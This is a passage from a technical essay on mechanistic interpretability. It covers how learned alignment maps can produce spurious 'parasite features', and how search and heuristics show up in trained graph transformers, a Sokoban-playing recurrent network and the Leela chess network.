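A rotation by 45 degrees gives an axis halfway between the gender and number directions. A swap along this axis moves the base equally far in both. With the man's sentence as the base and the woman's as the source, the activity moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". With the roles reversed, it moves from (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender unit has no outgoing connections.

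Sutter and colleagues describe a "parasite feature", which needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. The alignment connects the two, so a difference between inputs changes the output even if the model never makes that connection itself.

In this example, the model's ordinary answers would expose the mistake. If the model gave feminine subjects plural verbs, it should write "are" after "The woman next to the counter" without any swap, but it writes "is". A parasite feature is more dangerous when the algorithm and the model already agree on every ordinary input, as a correct algorithm and an accurate model do.

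Parasites are easier to find with a more general linear map, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. Swapping one coordinate under such a map changes the base activity to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

Here *r* is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and *w* is the direction in which it changes the activity. With a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same, so the axis in the example had to lie between gender and number. A general linear map only requires that *r* · *w* = 1, so it can measure the difference along gender alone and still change the activity as much as necessary along the number direction.

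The push must change the answer if and only if the source comes from the other group. Suppose the groups are 2 units apart, inputs within a group differ by at most 0.1, and a push of 5 or more always changes the answer. A map that multiplies differences by 3 turns the gap between groups into a push of 6 and differences within a group into pushes of at most 0.3. If 0.3 is too little to change any answer, the swaps behave as predicted. Sutter and colleagues prove that conditions of this kind are sufficient for a parasite feature. A rotation cannot amplify differences, so the corresponding theorem for rotations requires the groups to be further apart.

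### Parasites in trained language models

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, where nobody had added a unit. They used a map that rotates the activity and then stretches two of its dimensions, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a plain rotation. In Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, they trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences to make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. The map worked on new pairs in many layers, and worked best in layer 4.

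They repeated this in two other models and measured how much the swaps shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation. In GPT2-Medium, the plain rotation and the more flexible map both gave a factor of about 13. Sutter and colleagues leave open why, but the plain rotation may have found a parasite there. For comparison, genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b gave a factor of about 74.

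The second experiment tested for a variable that researchers had good reason to expect, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. A benchmark of interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models do this too, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model uses a carry, replacing its value in "27 + 64" with the value from "18 + 11", which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the slightly more flexible map, such swaps worked very well at layer 20.

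Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. No method of addition has a variable like that, yet the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time for every size of shift. The layer evidently has one direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and others that raise or lower the answer. The success with a shift of 10 is therefore no evidence that the model connects the first direction to the others, though an experimenter could easily have reported it as the discovery of the carry.

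With the two dimensions removed from its activity, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needs these two dimensions for addition, but it isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The researchers moved the activity to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. All the sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change. In the genuine case of number agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, sentences with singular subjects lay where the model writes singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay where it writes plural ones.

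Despite these results, Llama could still have a carry variable, stored in a form that the map cannot isolate. But the results fit what Feucht and colleagues found in the same model, where neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding. If the sum is largely complete by then, the model has little use for a carry at layer 20.

An earlier debate concerned similar "interpretability illusions", in which a swap activates a direction that steers the output but is inactive in all ordinary runs. An experimenter might notice such a swap because it puts the network into an unusual state. But a parasite feature's steering direction may be active in ordinary runs, so the state after the swap may look normal. Defenders of the method also replied that a genuine variable can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses such directions isn't necessarily misleading. Sutter and colleagues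 accept that parasites do not depend on unused directions. In their view, a parasite is misleading because it joins two things that the model keeps separate.

### A correct prediction with the wrong cause

Even an alignment that involves no learned map can misdescribe how a network gets its answer. Suppose that in every test tree, the root has one child that is a leaf and one that is not, and the goal is below the second. Without using any information about the goal, a network finds the child that is not a leaf, stores it in a group of units H and gives it as the answer.

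A researcher proposes instead that the network searches by climbing from the goal to a child of the root, stores that child in H and gives it as the answer. On every test tree, this search and the network's actual heuristic put the same node into H. If H holds 2 on the base and 3 on the source, the answer should change to 3 after the swap under either procedure, and it does. The IIA is 100%, even though the network uses only a heuristic and does not perform the search the researcher described.

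The error appears when the goal is a leaf. If node 3 is the goal and has no children, while node 2 has a child, the network answers 2, but the proposed description predicts 3. The swaps could not reveal this error because they test what the network does with the contents of H, not how it computed them. Any two procedures for computing those contents that agree on all the test inputs give the same swap results.

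Limiting a description to the cases it predicts correctly doesn't guarantee that it gives the right algorithm for those cases. Partial abstractions usually handle exceptions this way, and adding a condition such as "when the goal is not a leaf child of the root" would make this description's predictions correct. But the description would still be wrong about the trees it covers, because the network finds the answer there by checking for leaves rather than by climbing from the goal.

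A researcher who tests only the last variable of a search learns very little about the search, because that variable is already the answer. Testing earlier variables, such as the goal's parent, can help.

### Which matches count as explanations

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the most developed reply. It compares the theorem about unrestricted maps with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any object runs almost any program if one can freely choose which physical states stand for which program states. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. The new theorem is stronger because causal abstraction already requires the causal relations to match, and a match is still guaranteed.

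Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the conclusion. They say that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm for which some map exists, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But an implementation in this sense need not explain anything. People usually want an explanation so they can predict what a system will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training, and a map built only for the known inputs is useless for this.

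They illustrate the point with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the two results, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. The arrows only have to feed into the same intermediate judgement of "same" or "different". If she were using an arbitrary lookup table, there would be no reason to expect her to succeed, because the table would have no entry for arrows.

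This explains what is wrong with the maps for untrained language models, which fail on new names, but it is less effective against parasite features. The carry map worked on additions that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map that made Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment, when it was supposed to depend on words like "delightful" or "awful". The swaps multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37 on sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all absent from the map's training data. If a model represents food and entertainment consistently, a parasite feature based on this distinction can generalise very well.

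A test of an alignment should use inputs on which the proposed algorithm and its rivals make different predictions about the model's ordinary behaviour, not just new examples of the same kind. If a review's topic determined the judgement, for example, the model should judge a negative review of a concert to be positive without any intervention. This kind of test doesn't help with the carry, because the proposed algorithm is correct and the model almost always is too, so the comparison with shifts of other sizes was more useful.

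Another reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large language model stores a causal variable in a form that linear maps cannot isolate. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols do store variables in such a form, representing each symbol by a direction and its position by the size of the activity. Allowing only linear maps would miss these variables, and even allowing only rotations would still permit some parasites. Sutter and colleagues think the close relation between the linear map's score and the model's accuracy favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

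Geiger and colleagues therefore require more generally that the variables be "native to how the system works". A native variable is one that the network itself fills in when it gets a new input, and that its later layers then use. They do not give a test for this, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between systems and tasks. The experiments on the carry suggest two practical signs of a native variable. Removing it should usually hurt performance, and ordinary inputs should already lie where the network gives the corresponding answers. The requirement seems right to me as a definition of the goal, but experimenters still have to work out how to check it in each case.

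### A search variable where the network guesses

These problems are particularly serious for hybrid networks, because the inputs on which a network guesses are the ones where an experimenter most wants to know whether it searches. The earlier hypothetical network runs backward chaining on 500 trees with near goals and checks for leaves on 500 trees with distant goals. With an unrestricted map, swaps of the goal's parent could succeed among all 1,000 trees, not just the 500 with near goals. Swaps could even succeed for trees that the network gets wrong, because the evaluation graph of Pîslar and colleagues contains no swaps between a tree and itself.

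Backward chaining would then have an IIA and a strength of 100%, and the procedure would leave nothing for the leaf check. This would be the best possible combined model by both measures, although it would be wrong about half of the trees. Lowering the minimum IIA makes such a result easier to reach, because the map no longer has to be perfect.

A parasite feature could do something similar with a rotation. On a long path, a network like the one Brinkmann and colleagues studied climbs several edges from the goal but runs out of layers before it reaches the root. Suppose the climb ends at node 9 in some trees and at node 12 in others, and that node 9 is always below the root's child 2 and node 12 is always below its child 3. Suppose also that the network picks a child by checking for leaves, without using the node where the climb ended. It then has one direction that separates 9 from 12 and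 another that switches the answer between 2 and 3.

An alignment that joins these directions would make the answer change from 2 to 3 whenever a swap replaces 9 with 12, as a complete search would predict. The network would then appear to have climbed all the way to the root, even though it had done only the first part of the search and then guessed, and the alignment had supplied the missing connection. The experimenter could detect this by checking whether the same kind of map can also join the end of the climb to an arbitrary answer. This check is one of the controls that a reported score needs.

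The objection does not affect all interchange experiments equally. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the whole outputs of attention heads and trained no alignment map, so the search they found on short paths cannot be an artifact of one. If someone used a learned alignment to claim that the model also searches on long paths, that claim would need much more support than a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

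## Does the network switch to a second algorithm, or does one algorithm run short?

A partial abstraction leaves out the inputs where the algorithm doesn't match the network, while a combined model assigns them to another algorithm. The better description depends on whether the network starts the same search on those inputs but doesn't finish it, or finds its answer in a different way.

Suppose a network can climb only five edges of a tree and the goal is eight edges below the root. If the search runs short, the network should still represent the node five edges above the goal, even though it can't connect that node to the root. If the network switches to a heuristic instead, there is no reason to expect it to represent that node. Accuracy won't distinguish the two cases, since either network may be wrong equally often. Both can also happen at once. On long paths, the network that Brinkmann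 and colleagues studied climbs as far as it can and also uses a heuristic that checks for leaves.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers on graphs whose connections run in one direction and never form a loop. Unlike in a tree, several paths can lead to the same node. The network receives the connections, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal.

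A problem's difficulty is its search depth, the number of steps a searcher must look ahead from the start to know which branch to take. If the goal is ten steps away but the only wrong branch ends after two, the search depth is two, because the searcher can rule out that branch by reaching its end.

The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of graph. In "naïve" graphs, the nodes stand in a row and each receives connections from up to four random earlier nodes. Most of these problems have a search depth of one or two, and depths above six almost never occur. "Star" graphs consist of chains of equal length that start at one central node, with the goal at the end of one chain. For "balanced" graphs, the researchers first chose the search depth, with every depth equally likely. They built a chain of that length from the start to the goal, and wrong branches at least as long. They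 also added a chain that leads into the start and extra nodes with random connections. Without these additions, the start would be the only node with no incoming connection, and every other node would have exactly one. A network might exploit such regularities instead of searching.

Each network was trained on 883 million examples. The one trained on naïve graphs had low accuracy at a search depth of five, even though its training data included some problems that deep. The one trained on star graphs did fairly well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones, perhaps because paths in a star never meet. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. The same architecture could therefore learn to search, but only from suitable data.

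Saparov and colleagues proposed that the successful network merges paths. For each node, it stores a set of other nodes reachable from it. In a chain from node 1 to node 5, after one layer, the set for node 1 contains node 2, the set for node 2 contains node 3, and so on. In the next layer, the network adds node 2's set to node 1's, which then includes node 3, while node 3's set grows to include nodes 4 and 5. One more layer adds node 3's set to node 1's, which then covers the entire chain. Ideally, the distance covered doubles with every layer, for all nodes at once. The network could also work backwards and store, for each node, the nodes that lead to it.

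To test this, they analyzed the network's computation on each example separately. They set each attention weight to zero, or to the largest value in its row, and checked whether the score of the network's answer fell by more than a fixed amount. For each operation that mattered, they replaced node labels in the input with unused ones to find which nodes the operation depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges linked every node on the path to the answer.

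They did this for 100 unseen examples at each search depth. Path merging explained almost all the examples in the networks that had learned the task, but the method did not find path merging in an untrained network with random weights. This control is important because a search through many operations might find some merges by chance.

The result shows that the merges exist and affect the answer. It doesn't rule out other influences, because the analysis discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or the goal. If a heuristic supplied a third of the winning node's score, the example would still count as explained. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some examples.

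### Incomplete merges

In another experiment, the network was trained on problems with search depths of at most 12. It also solved problems of depth 13 and 14, but failed on deeper ones. Its six layers were more than the task needs, so it had not run out of layers, as a network that climbs one edge per layer would. Saparov and colleagues found that many merges are incomplete, meaning that a node often takes over a smaller set than the largest one available at that layer. Training doesn't correct this, since merges that reach 12 steps already solve every training problem.

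A single incomplete merge could put the boundary between depths 14 and 15. If every merge doubled the network's reach, it would grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the third merge fell one step short, the reach would instead grow from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 14, and the network would solve every problem up to depth 14 and fail at 15. The sequence is made up, but it shows how one algorithm can produce a sharp boundary at a depth that neither the number of layers nor the training data would predict.

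A switch to a heuristic above depth 14 could produce the same drop in accuracy. The two explanations differ in what the network should contain on a problem of depth 15. If merging runs short, the set for the start should include the first 14 steps of the path and lack only the goal. An experimenter could overwrite that set with one from a similar graph where the goal is a step closer. This would make the network choose the right branch if it still relies on the set, but would have no effect if it has switched to a heuristic.

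The paper's title refers to another result, that fewer training runs succeeded on larger graphs and adding parameters did not help. In 2024, the researchers took this as a sign that ordinary training would not teach larger transformers to search. But their networks were small and learned only from graph problems. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, since the large models of 2026 produce near-optimal plans for restacking blocks when they write out their reasoning.

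### A search with a built-in fallback

Saparov and colleagues also trained small networks to write out a depth-first search one node at a time, and these struggled with larger graphs too. The theory in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* suggests that the difficulty lay in training rather than in what such a network can represent. Two layers are enough for an exact depth-first search, and their width needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, whereas the width of a single layer would need to grow with the square of that number.

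In the two-layer construction, one attention head raises the score of every unvisited child of the current node. Another raises the score of the node the search came from. The forward score is larger, so the network moves forward if there is an unvisited child and goes back otherwise. Both heads are active at every step, and no component switches between them.

The two scores can interfere when the current node has an edge back to the node the search came from, because that earlier node then receives points from both heads. In an experiment on graphs with 16 nodes, the network learned these cases last, after about 500 times as much training as the others needed. Moving forward and going back are both steps of depth-first search, although someone who saw only the mistakes might think that two algorithms were competing.

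With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, the network can also check before each move whether the goal is within

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, so three layers give 2 and six give 9. If an unvisited child is on a route that reaches the goal within *L* steps, the network moves there. Otherwise, it moves to the first unvisited child in order of label, or goes back if there is none.

When the goal is far away, this network chooses its next node without using the goal, as a crude heuristic would. A researcher testing for goal-directed search would find that the network matches it perfectly when the goal is within *L* steps and appears to guess beyond that. A two-algorithm model would fit these results, but it would need a separate record of visited nodes for each algorithm, while the network uses the same record whether the goal is near or far.

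An interchange intervention can test whether the network keeps only one record. If it does, swapping in a record that marks a certain child as visited should make the network avoid that child whether the goal is near or far. That result would favour a single algorithm with a fallback. So far this is a thought experiment, because the paper proves that such look-ahead networks exist, but not that training produces them.

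### One computation for two tasks

A network can also appear to contain a second algorithm when it has only one. For example, the graph network in *MINAR* finds the nodes reachable from a source by comparing its estimate of each node's distance with a threshold, rather than by running breadth-first search.

Each of the network's two layers carries out one round of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which updates the distance *d<sub>v</sub>* of every node *v*:

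$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,\big(d_u + w_{u,v}\big)$$

Here *u* runs through the neighbours of *v*, and *w<sub>u,v</sub>* is the length of the edge between them. The source starts with a distance of 0 and every other node with 1,000, which is more than the length of any path. After two rounds, the nodes within two steps of the source have small values, and the others are still near 1,000. To decide whether a node is reachable, the network computes

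$$-0.2927\,x + 2.6463$$

where *x* is its internal measure of the node's distance. It answers "reachable" if the result is positive, which is the case when *x* is below about 9.

Of the network's 18,432 connections, the 11 that matter most were enough for 98.3% accuracy on reachability. They were almost the same connections that compute the distance. Without them, accuracy fell to 82%, the score for calling every node reachable. Four more training runs led to the same shortcut.

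The network was trained on graphs with at most six nodes. It then got every answer right on 300 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, including trees added to provide more unreachable nodes. But changing the size of the graph does little to distinguish the two methods. The shortcut depends on edge lengths, which breadth-first search ignores. The methods give different answers only when a node is within two steps of the source but the edges are so long that *x* exceeds 9.

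An interchange test could miss this too. Breadth-first search tracks which nodes it has reached, and an experimenter could align "reached" with small distances and "not reached" with large ones. Swaps between graphs with ordinary edge lengths would then succeed. A better test would take its source values from the same graph with much longer edges. Under breadth-first search, this swap should change nothing, because the same nodes are within reach, but under the threshold, some nodes should become "unreachable". If the network did make this mistake, it would be because the same distance estimate fell on the wrong side of the threshold, not because a second algorithm took over.

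### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Several studies have examined networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search program or model of the rules. These networks are recurrent. Before each move, their three layers process the board three times, and their activity carries over to the next move.

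*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trained a probe to predict the direction in which a box will leave each square. Together, these directions form a plan. The probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers changed the represented direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if the box followed any of them that did not obviously ruin the level.

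When the network had to wait six steps before its first move while still processing the same board, its plan became longer and more accurate, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. On the levels that it could solve only after waiting, without the wait it put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

The player cannot stand still in the normal game, but it often walks in a circle without touching a box. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and making the player wait six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. In versions trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. Training therefore seems to have favoured delay while the plan is incomplete.

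None of this establishes that the plan comes from a search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no representation of how good each plan is, and the amount of waiting a level required did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

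Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about the same type of network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They drew the network's plan as arrows on the board and watched it develop. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a detour replaced a path that ran into an obstacle, or two boxes exchanged targets. The paper calls this a parallel bidirectional search.

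Their evidence for that label is a set of example pictures. They also tested levels where a box could take a short or a long route. When they added the probe's direction vectors to the activity of the last layer, the network pushed the box along the long route in 81% of cases, compared with 4% for random vectors of similar size. The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as it developed a clear representation of the plan. These results show that the plan guides the moves, which the two research teams already agreed on.

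The missing correlation with A* is weak evidence against search. A* examines one position at a time, so its effort depends on how many alternatives there are. If paths grow from every box and target at once, the time depends mainly on their length, and the levels that needed more waiting did have longer solutions. The definition of search is also so strict that even breadth-first search would hardly meet it, because breadth-first search never estimates how good a path is and returns the first one that reaches the goal.

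### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) resolved much of this disagreement by examining the weights. The network's activity has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 random plan channels reduced it by 41%.

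The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. The connections between channels then extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it. When a square has marks for several directions, these suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

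In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target comes to a fork. The straight branch continues ahead, turns and hits a wall. A negative value then travels from the wall back to the fork and weakens that branch, so the other branch can grow until it meets the path from the box. Forcing the values at the wall to be positive made the plan go through the wall instead. The same kind of intervention was tested in 512 levels to see whether it preserved the part of the plan that would otherwise have faded. It did so in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for channels that hold imminent ones.

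This is a search in the ordinary sense, since the network works through possible moves, abandons dead ends and tries alternatives. A probe could not find a separate value for each plan because a path's strength determines whether it survives, and that strength depends largely on which path is completed first. In an experiment that demonstrated this, the network started with two unfinished paths to the same target, one 13 steps long and the other 7. It chose the longer path when both were missing two squares, but the shorter one when the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two. In a normal game, neither path has a head start, so the shorter one usually wins, as in breadth-first search.

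Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and connections. This account therefore applies to more than one training run, but it covers only one architecture and one game.

### A signal that fades

The 2024 study also found that, on square boards filled by one long zigzag corridor, the network succeeded up to a width of 15 squares but failed from 16, no matter how long it waited. Waiting should have helped if the search only needed more time, so the failure gave some reason to suspect that the network used something other than its search on large boards.

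In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the plan channels shrink as a path gets longer. On one very large board, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. The training boards were 10 squares wide, so the weights only had to be strong enough for fairly short routes. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 and changed nothing else. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork, which it had failed even at 30 by 30.

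This is strong evidence that one algorithm runs short. On a board where the network failed, the researchers could see the plan growing in the usual way before it faded. Without that observation, the success of the stronger weights would not be enough, because a network with a separate heuristic for large boards might also improve if its search finished before the heuristic took over. Even with the stronger weights, the plan fades again on still larger boards, and multiplying the weights by 1.4 can trap it in a loop while values elsewhere change erratically.

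The experiment does not show what determines the moves after the plan has faded. Even on ordinary boards, the researchers cannot predict when the network will leave one box and move another. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the player's starting position by one square sometimes changes the chosen path for no apparent reason. The researchers attribute such choices to heuristics that they do not yet understand.

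### Heuristics inside a search

Many search algorithms contain heuristics. A* keeps a list of partly explored paths and always extends the one whose last position *n* has the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance that remains. In a maze on a grid, *h* could be the number of rows plus the number of columns between *n* and the exit, ignoring the walls. This is a guess from features of the position, and therefore a heuristic. But it only determines which path A* extends next. The algorithm returns a route only after it has reached the goal, and if *h* never overestimates the distance, that route is the shortest. A poor estimate just makes the search slower.

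The Sokoban network's preference for straight lines has a similar role. At the fork, it made the straight branch grow first, and the search corrected the choice when that branch hit a wall. Calling this a search algorithm plus a "go straight" algorithm would be misleading, because the preference affects moves only through the plan. The preference can still affect which route the network takes when several work, since the network doesn't always choose the shortest.

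A single algorithm is the better description of a hybrid network when the heuristic and the search depend on each other. In A*, for example, the search uses the heuristic's estimate at every step and can override it. When the two parts are independent, a combined model describes the network just as well and makes the separation visible. "Search if the goal is within five steps, otherwise check for leaves" can be written as one program, but its two parts never use each other's results, and a programmer could delete either without changing how the other works.

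The amount of searching can still vary. If *h* is always exactly right, A* can reach the goal without exploring any wrong turns. The network that Cohen and colleagues studied, which picks each step by its distance from the goal on an internal map, resembles this case. It may also switch to a second algorithm, but on the easy problems. On paths of fewer than four nodes, its attention was less concentrated on the edges at the current node and the goal, and it had learned two-node paths first. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it may look up the answer when the start and the goal share an edge.

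### Testing whether the heuristic works through the search

An experimenter can find out how a heuristic contributes by changing its estimate and observing both the search and the answer. Suppose a maze has a left and a right corridor that both lead to the exit. On this base maze, the network's estimate ranks the left corridor higher, and the network outputs "left". On a second maze, the source, the estimate ranks the right corridor higher. When the experimenter copies the source estimate into the base run, the network outputs "right".

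There are two possible reasons. The new estimate may have sent the search into the right corridor, where it found a route to the exit. Or the estimate may have affected the answer directly, whatever the search found. To distinguish them, the experimenter repeats the swap but also holds *E*, the network's record of what it has explored, at its values from the ordinary base run. In the notation used for interchange interventions, the heuristic works only through the search if

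$$N_{h \leftarrow s}(b) \neq N(b) \quad\text{but}\quad N_{h \leftarrow s,\;E \leftarrow b}(b) = N(b)$$

If the new estimate changes the answer only when the search can change in response, a single algorithm like A* is the better description. If the answer remains "right" even with the record held fixed, the heuristic affects the output separately from the search. Both may be true to some degree, so the experimenter should compare the probabilities of the two answers as well as the answers themselves.

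This test requires the experimenter to locate both the estimate and the record, and a learned alignment could connect things that the network keeps separate. It also works only if the estimate is in the network's activity. The Sokoban network's preference for straight lines is in its weights, so copying activity from another run would not change it. The experimenter would have to weaken the connections that extend paths in a straight line, or strengthen the ones that turn corners. If the preference only guides the search, the network should still solve levels with only one possible route, though perhaps more slowly. Its choices should change mainly where several routes work.

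For the tree-climbing network on long paths, I expect the test to show that the leaf check has its own route to the output, because the check changes the candidate nodes' scores directly instead of guiding the climb.

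## Does the search result decide the output? Evidence from chess

If a heuristic has its own route to the output, a network could find the right answer by looking ahead and still give the heuristic's answer. Experiments on a chess network suggest this happens.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal use, a separate program searches through possible moves with the network's help. But the network's policy output gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, and always playing the most probable move beats most amateurs. Any look-ahead in that pass has to happen inside the network.

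### Future moves on the board

To find positions where heuristics were likely to fail, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one clearly best move and a known best line of play. In a typical puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They discarded puzzles in which a much smaller chess network gave the player's moves a realistic chance, and puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

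Leela is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends on the final activity at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela represents future moves on their squares too, and tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the best move. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss them. Then they patched activity from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the best move. For a move with probability *p*,

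$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10 (the 15 layers are numbered from 0), patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size takes a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares averaged only 0.55, leaving out the changed square and the one where the first move lands.

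They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each entry controls how much information one square takes from another. Setting the entry for these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while zeroing all the other 4,095 had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

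Another experiment suggests that Leela also computes what the third move would achieve. Some of its heads attend along the moves of one type of piece, such as a rook. When the third move was a rook to h4, the researchers stopped the rook heads from taking information from h4, except for the move itself. This should hide what the rook would do from there. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while the same intervention on heads for other pieces had little effect.

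Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. They removed every puzzle that the small network could solve, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary positions. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not see what happens when look-ahead and the final move disagree. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the single attention entry had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

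### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh move was small, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Which heads mattered depended on the pattern of landing squares and on whether the line ended in checkmate. The head in layer 12 mattered most in checkmates, and it could carry information from the fifth move as well as the third when the same pattern of squares occurred later in the line.

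We would expect that reuse from a general procedure, but Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned "knight sacrifice, forced capture, rook mate" as one large pattern involving several squares, in which case patching any of those squares would disturb it. For the tree-climbing network, Brinkmann and colleagues showed how each step determines the next. Nobody has yet done this for Leela, so although there is good evidence that it looks ahead, the evidence that it uses a particular search algorithm is weak.

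Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Leela therefore looks ahead along both lines, but this does not show that it compares them internally, because probabilities add up to 100% and anything that weakens one move makes the others more likely. The layer-12 head seemed to handle the two lines separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer Leela network evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. Perhaps each line only supports its own first move, and the comparison happens when the network turns the scores into probabilities.

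In some puzzles, the head connected the squares of the best line even though Leela ranked a different move higher. Something other than look-ahead must have determined Leela's output in those puzzles.

### Solutions that appear and disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such cases by reading a move from every layer. To find the move that Leela ranks highest after layer 8, for example, they zeroed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy output. They did not train a probe to read the activity, so the moves they found cannot come from a probe that solved the position itself.

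The moves get better with depth, but not steadily. The readings had Elo chess ratings of 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, while the full network's rating was 2,268. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which meant it could follow the winning line after the first move.

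In one forgotten puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate on the player's next move. The sacrifice was the most probable move from layer 8 until the last layer, and had a probability of 57% after layer 13. In the last layer it fell to 35.99%, just below a losing pawn move at 36.12%.

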